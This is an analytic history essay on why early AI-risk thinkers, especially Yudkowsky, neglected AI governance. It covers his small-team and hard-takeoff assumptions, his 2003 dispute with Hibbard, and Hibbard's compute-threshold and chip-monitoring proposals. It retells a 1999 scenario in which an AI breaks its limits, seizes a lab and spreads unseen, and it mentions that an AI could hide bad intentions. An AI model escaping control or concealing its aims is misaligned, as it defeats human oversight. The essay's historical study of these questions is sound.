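# Why early AI-risk thinkers neglected governance, and how that changed

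## The small-team scenario and why it made politics look irrelevant

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Around 2000, hardly anyone who feared that AI might cause human extinction worked on governance. The people who feared this were a small circle of programmers, philosophers and futurists, many of whom knew one another from internet mailing lists. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many of them also believed in the small-team scenario, in which one small group, perhaps in secret, suddenly builds the first AGI and so determines the outcome for everyone. They worked on how such a group could build a safe machine, and put little effort into legislation, public persuasion or agreements between states. The scenario may have caused this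 neglect, but they also had other reasons to stay away from politics, and the reasons are hard to separate.

The most vivid picture of the scenario is *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a "hoped-for timeline" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged twenty. He posted it in October 1999 to a mailing list of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In this imagined future, the whole planet donates its spare processor time to charity one day a month. Little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist when he wrote, asks to use that day's processor time. A press release mentions an AI test in vague technical language. An opposition group denounces the Institute, as it does every year, and the press pays little attention.

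In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI starts to run on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning, Eastern time, it gets past whatever had held it back and begins to rewrite itself completely. The only sign of this is on a screen in one room at the Institute. By ten the AI has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and by eleven its molecular machines are spreading unseen through the atmosphere. If the National Security Agency has noticed anything odd on the internet, it calls off the alert around then. The Singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, comes at two in the afternoon. He noted approvingly that this left "no time to panic."

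The post is playful and describes a wish. Yudkowsky was also less committed to secrecy than it suggests. In *Re: The next 100 months*, written the same day, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded that a project that keeps too quiet never gets the resources it needs, and concluded that honesty was still the best policy. But governments have almost no part in the story, and the people on the screen side of the door don't seem to mind their absence.

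People argued about such futures mainly on two mailing lists. The Extropians list was a forum for libertarian transhumanists, and its prominent members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, according to *A double feature on the extropians*. A second list, SL4, split off from it in early 2000, and a participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that AGI was the big subject there. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit built around Yudkowsky's ideas, was founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford that lasted from 2005 to 2024. He also sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, according to a post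 titled *everything-list and the Singularity*.

### What the scenario contained

The small-team scenario centred on the seed AI, a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to Yudkowsky. A seed AI starts below human level and rewrites itself to become more intelligent, and each rewrite makes it better at the next one. Its builders only have to produce a program good enough at programming to take over the work of improving itself, rather than design a superhuman mind themselves, so a handful of people might be enough.

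In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed starting with one or two full-time developers and later growing to a couple of dozen staff, some of them for publicity. He did not at first think they could do it alone. The plan called for an open-source effort and a whole commercial industry to share the work, because a mind looked too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. The small-team scenario in its pure form came slightly later, when he added a note after the Institute's founding that a private research team might manage with far fewer resources.

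Hardware was a lesser worry. In *Re: Singularity?*, a message from September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) listed a desktop computer and a compiler among the few things anyone needed to speed up AI. The following month's timeline did call for using the entire planet's spare computing capacity, but Yudkowsky soon dropped that idea. He wrote in the *Plan* that a primary reason was the chance of public or government opposition, because a program running all over the internet would be a tempting target for regulation. A decade later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight. They thought there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody solved it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) summed up this picture as "brain in a box in a basement".

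Takeoffs also differ in speed. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours to months, while in a soft takeoff the same rise takes years to decades. Usage varied slightly. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document nearly as long as a book, defined a hard takeoff as one lasting days or hours and counted months as slow. According to LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a takeoff could be softer if the learning method demands more than the hardware can provide, or if the AI has to learn from real-world feedback, which arrives only as fast as real events happen.

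Yudkowsky gave two reasons for assuming the hard version, and only the second gives grounds for neglecting governments. The first was engineering caution. A bridge that can carry tanks can carry a minivan, so a designer should plan for the most powerful and least controllable AI. Someone could plan for a hard takeoff in this way without predicting one, and still lobby for treaties. The second reason was that he thought an extremely fast takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario".

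The public would get no warning, and the builders might not either. Yudkowsky advised builders to assume that an AI could probably hide bad intentions, and that the first version to pass human level had to be free of unrecoverable errors. As a remedy, he proposed Friendly AI, the Institute's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. He thought the AI had to want to remain Friendly, because an AI able to rewrite itself could remove rules that it merely obeyed.

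### From scenario to strategy

The argument from this picture to the view that politics hardly matters depends on four premises. They are usually blended together in the early writings, but they play different roles in the argument, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

A regulator cannot license or inspect a project too small to be noticed, and a treaty binds only the groups willing to declare themselves. Yudkowsky went further in 2001, arguing that if AI research were outlawed, the most advanced project would probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. His argument depends more on cheap hardware than on small teams. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that humanity relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that computers would keep improving regardless of the law, and would bring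 AI within reach of non-compliant nations, then of factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement".

If only the small-team assumption is wrong, and AGI takes a large organisation and a conspicuous machine, then a government can find the project and prohibit it before takeoff begins. The speed of the takeoff then matters much less. Officials need no theory of Friendliness to cut the power to a building, so they could stop or delay the project, though they still could not certify it as safe. The Institute in the 1999 timeline is not hidden either. It issues a press release, and nobody takes it seriously. If officials can see a project but ignore it, somebody has to persuade them to pay attention, and that is a political task.

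A fast takeoff is an argument against a different sort of policy, regulation after the fact. Governments commonly wait for an accident, hold an inquiry and then pass a statute. That approach is useless if the takeoff is too fast for them to respond, and Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an AI might reach superintelligence faster than "researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". Taken alone, though, a fast takeoff is an argument for legislating sooner, so that rules are already in force when it happens. If only the premise of speed fails, and the takeoff lasts years, even a project that began in secret will be noticed before it finishes. Governments would then have time to seize it, bargain with it or fund a rival.

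The small-team scenario made public persuasion look pointless mainly because it assumed that the first success decides everything. In Yudkowsky's default scenario of 2001, the first AI to improve itself past human level holds, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Persuading ninety-nine out of a hundred AI groups to be careful would then achieve nothing if the hundredth finished first, and would be unnecessary if a careful group did. On this view, the sensible course was to be that careful group or to advise it. Yudkowsky would later call this a local strategy, as opposed to a majoritarian one, which needs most actors to cooperate. Agreements between states also looked redundant if the winning machine might itself become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

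Yudkowsky described this power as a direct consequence of the speed of self-improvement, so anyone who doubts a hard takeoff has some reason to doubt that the first success would be decisive. *Tracing the steps* quotes Hanson, who framed the disagreement in 2011 as whether "some small nucleus" would control all resources or a whole civilisation would take part. If many groups end up with powerful AIs, what the majority does matters again, and standards, liability and treaties could all influence it. That world is not obviously safer. One assumption Yudkowsky told designers to plan for was that a single unfriendly AI, possibly among millions, could severely damage humanity. If he was right, governance is both harder and more necessary when the first success is not decisive.

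The last claim is that safety depends on insight that no rule can capture. Yudkowsky compared AI with nanotechnology, where a published guideline asked designers to encrypt a replicating device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for that, but has no obvious way to check whether programmers avoided rationalising when they explained their values to an AI. He thought a law on Friendliness would be like a law requiring modular code, because programmers who understand the idea would follow it anyway and the rest would produce something that only looks right. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could verify. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory.

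This is a good argument that a legislature could not prescribe a safe design. It does not apply to a ban, which only requires officials to recognise AI research, and when Yudkowsky argued against bans he cited cheap computing and small projects instead. If this premise alone were false, there would be a recipe for safety that an outsider could check. Enforcing it against a hidden team would still be hopeless, but publishing it might be enough, since any team that wanted to survive would have reason to use it. The main work of governance would then be to spread that standard.

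Yudkowsky also believed that slowing AI down would be bad, which none of the four implies. In 2000 he wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before a war fought with nanotechnology. In 2001 he added that more computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to work out Friendliness, so each year of delay allows less capable people to build one. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to oppose even effective regulation.

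### Rival explanations for the neglect

Distrust of government is the most obvious rival explanation for the neglect of governance. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, counted "anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the favourite topics of the Extropians list, and the signature under the 1999 timeline reads "Voting for Libertarians". He also objected in principle to regulating Friendliness, on the grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" does not work well as a social process. Someone with these views might have avoided governments whatever their theory of AI. If distrust was the main reason, people who gave up the small-team scenario should have continued to oppose regulation.

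A person can accept the state's authority and still expect politicians to handle the problem badly. Yudkowsky expected Congress to settle on something like unbreakable versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he considered unworkable. He was just as doubtful that states would act together. He wanted to see a test case, such as the worldwide abandonment of nuclear weapons, before anyone promised to turn the planet away from computing. This kind of pessimism should weaken if politicians show that they understand the problem.

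Lack of money may explain more than either. An institute that plans for one or two developers will neglect nearly everything, including governance. The 2010 paper partly supports this explanation. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce and made Friendly AI their main approach, but they also listed international cooperation and ways to avoid an AI arms race among the subjects worth research. They called themselves "too small to carry out all the needed research". If this explanation is right, governance work should grow with the budget, whatever anyone believes about takeoff.

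There was also very little AI to govern. In 2010 the same authors acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a machine of human-level intelligence, and they devoted a section to whether concern was premature. A legislator in 2003 had no product to inspect and no accident to investigate, and few voters had any reason to care. If this lack of AI was the real obstacle, interest in governance should have risen as AI visibly progressed, and people who never believed in the small-team scenario should have neglected governance about as much as those who did.

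## The Singularity Institute's first plans, 1999 to 2001

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote before the Singularity Institute existed and revised afterwards, shows that he already wanted governments kept away from AI when he thought building it would take a whole industry. In June 1999 he told a mailing list that he had just begun mapping a path from the existing software industry to a self-improving AI. In *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message of 1 January 2000, he announced the finished document and gave 2010 as the target date.

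The path starts with a new programming language and an open-source AI architecture that would make software cheaper to write. Companies would adopt the architecture to save money, and volunteers would keep improving it. A central project, code-named Elisson, would turn the result into a seed AI only near the end. Every government would have noticed an industry of that size.

### The race against nanotechnology

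Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to arrive before AI. For each technology he estimated a "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) date, the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology he had put the midpoint of his estimate at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020, so without a push it would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. He put uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040 and saw no way to speed it up enough, but AI was easier to speed up. He allowed four years to start an AI gold rush and six for everything else.

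He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and to use them at once for blackmail or attack. He argued that these weapons would lack the built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely. He admitted that he had trouble picturing the descent into war and had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. This was thin support for a forecast on which the whole timetable depended. Neither nanotechnology of this kind nor AGI had arrived by 2010.

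The deadline gave Yudkowsky a reason to resist regulation that did not depend on disliking governments. A US patent lasted twenty years, and he feared that somebody might patent an algorithm that a thinking machine needed, and that war would come before the patent ran out. He thought even a five-year patent would be too long. By the same reasoning, a wise regulator who delayed AI by five years would do as much damage as a foolish one. Someone who believed this would want to evade the law under almost any government, whatever the size of the project.

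The *Plan* presents AI mostly as a means of rescue. Yudkowsky wanted later versions of the AI to have a safe goal system, and he worried that AI used throughout the economy could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. But he also wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got. With these priorities, he was unlikely to ask the state to slow AI down for safety. His fallbacks, in case nanotechnology came first, were also mostly jobs for private groups. They included survival stations in space and a crude seed AI, designed in advance, that would run on much faster computers.

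### Keeping politicians out

Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest and safest route required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, supercomputer suppliers who would believe in the project or ignore it when the time came, and "no interference from politicians". He doubted he would get all this, since it depended on hardly anyone outside a technophile minority hearing of the Singularity and believing in it. Still, he thought that if the project could finish without becoming a public policy issue, maybe it should. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he predicted "a madhouse" if the transition happened in public and took longer than milliseconds.

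Yudkowsky wrote that if legislators did take an interest, supporters should oppose any attempt to regulate AI and evade any rules that passed. He did not expect an enforceable American ban unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought a ban on government funding, or a duty to disclose research, was more likely. Some laws, which he chose not to describe, might be inconvenient enough to drive the project to Australia or, if necessary, to China, so he wanted it to keep copies of its materials in several offshore locations. He also hoped legislators might hesitate to ban an industry that would simply leave, though he gave that only a slight chance. Under a complete ban, he wrote, the project "may need to go underground", and it could switch to anonymous, encrypted contributions with no central administration.

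These were contingency plans, and he hedged them. He did not ask that the project be ready to vanish at a moment's notice, and he wanted to fight patent disputes in court before moving any work abroad. He also wanted the state's support and protection. The Institute was to be a tax-exempt charity, with sites in places where principled police would protect them from violent opponents.

Yudkowsky was planning an open-source industry with public websites and corporate users, so he could not argue that his project would be too small or too hard to find for the law to reach. He also worked out how the project could hide if a government turned against it. He would hardly have needed this defence if he had thought regulation was bound to fail.

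Some of his hostility was toward government. Yudkowsky imagined the software industry setting up its own board to sort valid patents from bad ones, and expected "government critters" to scream about losing authority they had been "too dumb to use responsibly". When discussing the mass unemployment that rapid progress in AI might cause, he repeated his father's saying that a modern government in Ford's day would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He proposed that his own side respond to the problem by speeding up applications that would help people adapt, such as educational AI, and holding off on those that would raise productivity too fast.

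But he was almost as wary of his own board of directors. In his "nightmare scenario", a working seed AI is nearly ready to run, and the funders on the board lose their nerve or start meddling with its design. He therefore wanted the staff to be free to quit together and take the code with them. He thought letting supporters vote would be no better, because power would go to whoever decided who could vote. He believed the deep policy questions were really engineering questions, and wanted to leave them to the engineers who would have answered them if the stakes had been lower.

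Yudkowsky's distrust therefore extended to anyone who might overrule the programmers. Engineers may well know best whether a design will work, but knowing the source code gives them no special authority to decide what an AI should want on everybody's behalf. He thought it was enough that a person who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", which is a very low standard for a decision made for all of humanity.

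The *Plan* also contains a more direct reason than hostility for neglecting governance. Yudkowsky adopted a rule from Dan Clemmensen, another believer in the Singularity, who held that existing society was good enough to reach it and that radical changes would probably cause delay. Yudkowsky shortened this to "Don't meddle" and warned against getting sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics, so on this view even a sympathetic government was a distraction.

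A shortage of money also kept Yudkowsky from lobbying in 2000, but it does not explain why he gave lobbying such a low priority. With $100,000 to $1 million, he would have hired two developers. With about $10 million, he would have added professional writers and an evangelist for the software. He expected to set up a sister organisation for political lobbying only when the budget reached $100 million to $1 billion.

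### From an industry to a private team

In May 2000, in another message headed *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Yudkowsky released a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his theory of how to build a seed AI. The Institute was founded that July. He later added a note at the top of the *Plan* saying that much of it was obsolete, largely because he now understood seed AI better. He wrote that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently plan to develop its software in the open. He had replaced the long sequence of technologies with three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. The document still contained the passages about evading regulation when he last modified it in April 2001.

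Yudkowsky had already published his hostility to regulation in January when he concluded, in mid-2000, that a small private team could do the whole job, so that conclusion cannot have caused the hostility. The hostility may have contributed to the conclusion, since he had already made the project quieter for political reasons when he gave up the idea of running it across the internet. But he attributed the later switch to a private team to progress in theory.

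The dates do not rule out other parts of the small-team scenario as causes, because the industry version ended in much the same way. Yudkowsky saw very little chance that a seed AI would stop at merely human ability. In that version, the Institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars, and run the latest version of the AI. The AI would develop nanotechnology in a couple of weeks at most, and would reveal itself once there were enough tiny machines to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. If AI development ended this way, governments could do little except get in the way, however many programmers had worked on the earlier stages. His belief in a sudden and decisive first success may have contributed to his hostility from the start.

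### The policy chapter of 2001

By June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky was treating AI itself as a threat to human survival. His chapter on policy cites Bostrom's list of eleven sudden disasters that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth. The list is in order of probability, and badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. Yudkowsky then weighs three policies and marks his verdict in each heading, with a minus sign for regulation and for the relinquishment that Bill Joy had called for, and a plus sign for selective support.

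Between the two documents, Yudkowsky changed his mind about how many people it would take to build AGI and began to take the danger from AI much more seriously. He still opposed regulation after both changes, so his opposition probably had a separate cause. Distrust of government is the obvious candidate, and his sense of urgency is another, since he still believed that delay made things worse.

Yudkowsky argued against regulation partly because he expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later criticised this remark, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), for overlooking the political process. *Creating Friendly AI* nevertheless describes a precaution that a legislature could have required. Yudkowsky proposed that every self-improving program should count its own improvements and stop if they came much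 too fast. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, for example, 50,000 within 24 hours would page the programmers and trigger a shutdown. He called this a fairly mundane piece of programming. The counter was makeshift and would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good improvements, and a hidden team could ignore a law requiring it. Still, an inspector could check for it without understanding anything about Friendliness.

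Yudkowsky also argued that something about the most advanced projects already tended to ensure Friendliness, and Hibbard took him to mean that regulation was unnecessary. That argument is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's worry that cheaper computing would let less capable people build an AI. If he was right about that, the leading project's position might depend more and more on its hardware, which would make its lead weaker evidence that its builders understood the danger.

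Yudkowsky argued against relinquishment, saying that some people try to stop change altogether when they should be choosing between changes. Society never goes back twenty years or even stands still, he wrote, so every solution has to be a way forward. As an example, he compared a policy that carries a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe with one that has a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 per cent chance of raising it to 90 per cent. The second policy's overall risk is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times as high. He thought that people who found every existential risk equally unacceptable might choose it anyway, because only the second policy offers any hope of escaping risk entirely.

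In an email of April 2001, Yudkowsky accused Joy of this mistake, using different figures. He gave relinquishment a 1 per cent chance of success. If it failed, rogue factions would build the technology in secret, with a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe. He put the risk of going ahead openly at 20 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the figures, which he offered only as illustrations. If failure carries a 60 per cent risk, relinquishment is the better choice when its chance of success is above two in three. If the risk is 30 per cent, the chance need only be above one in three. He needed evidence about how well bans work and how dangerous secret projects are, but the email contains none.

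The email was a reply to Eugene Leitl, who had asked for something milder than relinquishment, that people "just hold the horses until we're ready". Such a delay can be useful even if it eventually fails. Yudkowsky answered that he had explained why slowing down would increase the risk, and that Leitl had to explain in at least as much detail why it would reduce it. He also argued that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, because success with Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than the reverse. But slowing nanotechnology down would also put AI first. He had rejected that option in the *Plan*, with a maxim that attempts to suppress a technology only inflict more damage. His worry about cheap hardware is a better objection, because computers would keep improving during any delay.

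Selective support fits Yudkowsky's rule of choosing between changes, since it favours some projects over others without forbidding any. It needs no law, and a misjudged grant binds only the people who accept it. But to pick out the careful projects, a funder must tell real Friendliness from imitation, the same difficulty he had raised against legislation. Support also doesn't restrain a rival that has its own money, so it protects everyone only if the favoured project finishes first and its success ends the danger from the others. The plus sign for selective support therefore depends on the small-team scenario much more than the minus signs do.

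Yudkowsky even expected success with Friendly AI to improve politics. He thought a Friendly AI that took part in political debate would make the debate less biased, and one with a share of political power would make altruistic decisions. Until then, he saw little reason to involve the public. If a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff before society had changed greatly, he wanted the builders to call the Institute's "Friendship Evangelist", who should tell nobody else, "including me".

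## The 2003 dispute over whether AI could be regulated

In May 2003 Yudkowsky spent three weeks arguing with Bill Hibbard about whether governments could make AI safe. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had published *Super-Intelligent Machines* the year before. On 9 May he posted his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines to SL4 and to a mailing list for AGI researchers. Yudkowsky replied the next day, listing the beliefs about AI that he thought lay behind Hibbard's call for regulation and rejecting all of them. The exchange is therefore unusually direct evidence of why Yudkowsky thought politics was irrelevant.

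Hibbard began with the question of who would own the machines. He expected individual researchers to come up with the ideas behind AI, but not to keep control of them. The researchers would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or a government might seize the ideas and forbid publication, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would therefore run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the five-thousand-dollar computers on researchers' desks. The owners would also choose the AIs' goals, which meant profit for a corporation and political or military power for a government.

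He thought that the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and that only a wealthy organisation could run one. He wanted a strong public movement to press for regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. Governments already restrained companies that made dangerous cars or polluted the environment, and he expected AI regulation to work in much the same way.

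Yudkowsky mostly feared that a well-meaning team would make a mistake, while Hibbard was mostly worried about a rich organisation getting what it wanted. Hibbard even thought the Institute's guidelines would help such an organisation. The guidelines used words like "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself and still claim to comply.

### The assumptions Yudkowsky rejected

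Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard's recommendations seemed to come from "an extremely different model of AI" and broke that model down into six assumptions. Hibbard answered each one on 11 May.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". An intelligent system understands the long-term effects of what it does. |
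| 2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on algorithms too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones. |
| 3. There is no seed AI, no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. AIs enter society bit by bit. | He asked where Yudkowsky had got this, since his book discussed how to train young AIs and how AIs would evolve. |
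| 4. AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| 5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | They already do this for nuclear power. It will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
| 6. Officials can understand the choices that matter, and society's conflict with the builders over them matters more than the builders' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

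The third assumption is nearly the reverse of the small-team scenario, and Yudkowsky explained how much depended on it. He was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM, as in a hard takeoff". He did not worry about powerful organisations' programs, even those with major social effects, if they could not rapidly improve themselves. If such programs raised issues that officials could understand and voters disagreed about, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". He more or less granted that politics could deal with the kind of AI Hibbard described, but he expected a different kind to decide humanity's future.

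This is good evidence that the scenario led him to neglect governance, though it was not his only reason. He could have raised the last three objections even if he had expected a slow takeoff, because they are about whether anyone can specify an AI's morality, whether an inspector can check it, and whether there is anything to vote on. He had also opposed regulation earlier, when he thought building AI would take a whole industry.

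His argument that there was nothing to vote on is the least convincing of these. He thought a Friendly AI should be capable of moral improvement, as civilisations are, so its builders should use a fair method that represented the whole species. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it representative ones. He said people fighting over the AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". In his view, people who wanted an AI to serve only themselves were an accidental danger to everyone, because they had not understood the problem and their AI would not do what they thought they had told it to do.

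Yudkowsky's argument works only if the skill needed to control an AI always comes with the goodwill to use it fairly. He defended this assumption mainly by saying that he found the alternative hard to believe. If a company can make an AI follow instructions reliably without first solving morality, it matters a great deal who gives the instructions, and Hibbard was right to treat that as a political question.

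Two years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had considered the possibility of a world like Hibbard's, in which differences in funding came to matter much more than differences in researchers' intelligence. Humanity's safety would then depend on how widely the AI community accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. In such a world, it makes sense to try to influence most AI builders, by regulation or otherwise.

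Yudkowsky also agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, though his reason was still that computing power could replace understanding when building an AI but not when making it Friendly. This is a better argument for limiting large computers than any Hibbard gave. Such a limit would stop a careless builder as well as a greedy one. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in his reply.

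### Goertzel's diagnosis

Durant Schoon, another list member, defended the Institute and wrote that if people could not control an AI's rapid ascent, no regulatory guidelines would help. On 23 May Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was developing a system called Novamente, suggested that the most important disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Some thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, given a radical insight into AI design and a system that happened to improve itself well. Others expected a soft takeoff, which would leave room for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

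Hibbard accepted most of this on 26 May. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that it could take years or even decades more for intelligence to rise sharply to very high levels. He expected slow progress partly because researchers had not worked out how to connect words with sensory experience, such as "horse" with the sight, sound and smell of one, and doing so would take much faster computers. He also thought that even an intelligent machine would need a lot of experience, as people do, before it could use its intelligence well. Yudkowsky had been wrong to say that Hibbard assumed there would be no intelligence explosion, since Hibbard did expect one eventually.

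Hibbard doubted that anyone could hide such a machine for long in a wealthy, open society full of whistle-blowers. But he conceded that there was no point worrying about regulation if the Singularity came too quickly for the public and government to react. He also thought that regulating AI in 2003 would do more harm than good, and that politicians would feel no serious pressure to act until machines showed real intelligence.

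These concessions weakened Hibbard's plan. He did not expect people to demand a rule until they were frightened, and politics is slow, so the plan needed a long interval between the first alarming machines and the point at which nobody could stop them. This was the main reason the speed of takeoff mattered to him.

Goertzel's diagnosis leaves out that Hibbard and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on how much depended on which AI came first. Hibbard thought that without regulation, an unsafe AI would probably become the seed of the Singularity. He wanted the state to make sure the first one was safe, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a careful team to win. So the belief that the first success decides everything does not by itself lead to the neglect of governance.

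In the same message, Hibbard answered the objection that regulation would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He wrote that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could have enormous resources. He put the US federal budget at $2.3 trillion and imagined a safe-AI project on a comparable scale. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate, which he called a disturbing problem, but he hoped that dictatorships would continue to disappear and that democracies would learn to work together.

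Goertzel later repeated the diagnosis. The post *Goertzel on Friendly AI* quotes his summary of what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He listed the likelihood of hard takeoffs among people's reasons for believing it.

### Hibbard's draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that nobody who had argued for regulating AI had yet managed to do so. Hibbard replied three days later, after warning that he had no experience of politics, security or law enforcement and that professionals would need to improve his ideas.

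His rule covered any artefact that learned, meaning that its responses changed over time, and that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing it learned to pursue. A legislature could keep the threshold and the means of enforcing it while replacing happiness with another safety standard or an outright ban.

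Hibbard guessed, based on the opinions of various experts, that N should be 10^15 operations per second. He wanted a number high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated but low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human. Projects that needed more power for mundane learning could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses. Yudkowsky had put the speed of a single chip in 2001 at about a billion operations per second, so the threshold equaled about a million of those chips. IBM had already announced plans for a machine of that speed in 2005.

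Hibbard sketched a strict version and a looser one. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold. He compared this project to the Manhattan Project, which had pursued more than one bomb design, and hoped the government project's huge budget would draw talented designers away from outlaw projects. The looser version also let the government license outside projects, with inspectors working inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying, and the national academies of engineering and science would oversee the reviews.

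Hibbard proposed monitoring hardware to catch illegal AI projects. Chips are everywhere, but they come from relatively few factories, and the industry was already discussing whether to build copyright protection into every chip. He opposed that idea, but thought a similar mechanism could be built into powerful chips. Each one would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single, tightly connected problem, and would stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The government could also keep the most powerful chips off the open market and supply them only to certified server centres.

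The mechanism would apply to chips faster than N/M operations per second, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. With N at 10^15, the limit would be 10^12 or 10^11. Someone using only unrestricted chips would need at least 1,000 or 10,000 of them to reach the threshold. Hibbard thought 10^12 operations per second was plenty for graphics and sound, the main reasons people needed computing power close at hand.

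Police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people and some of them would take bribes or fall out with one another. International treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate inspection. These measures would be needed only until the Singularity, when safe AIs would take over the problem.

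Hibbard's scheme answered an objection that the Institute's director, Brian Atkins, had raised in October 2000, when he asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed. Under the scheme, the government would instead watch factories, large computers and groups of experts. A lone programmer could escape notice, but Hibbard thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a large facility, even though people liked to root for "the little garage-shop operations".

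Hibbard himself pointed out some weaknesses in his proposal. Quantum computing might give anyone with $100 million vastly more computing power, or Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. He also imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and setting up a project in Kazakhstan. A PlayStation 2 peaked at about six billion operations per second, so a million of them would reach about six times the threshold without any restricted chips. They would have been hard to connect into one efficient machine, but the example shows how heavily the proposal relied on detecting bulk purchases of ordinary products.

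The threshold also has a flaw that Hibbard did not mention, since a machine running at a tenth of the speed can do the same work in ten times as long. Partly for this reason, present-day thresholds usually count the total operations used in training. A fixed number also goes out of date. By 2023 one high-end AI chip could perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Yudkowsky's old worry about cheap hardware applies here. A government that raises the limit to keep up with the market gives up some of the protection, but one that keeps it low has to control more machines every year.

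Three days before, Hibbard had also written that prohibiting AI was technically impossible because people would build outlaw AIs. Yet the strict version of his proposal would have prohibited private projects above the threshold. He could reply that his ban, unlike a permanent one, had to hold only until the government's project succeeded. That distinction is sensible, but the scheme then depends on the government's AI being safe.

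### Happiness as a standard of safety

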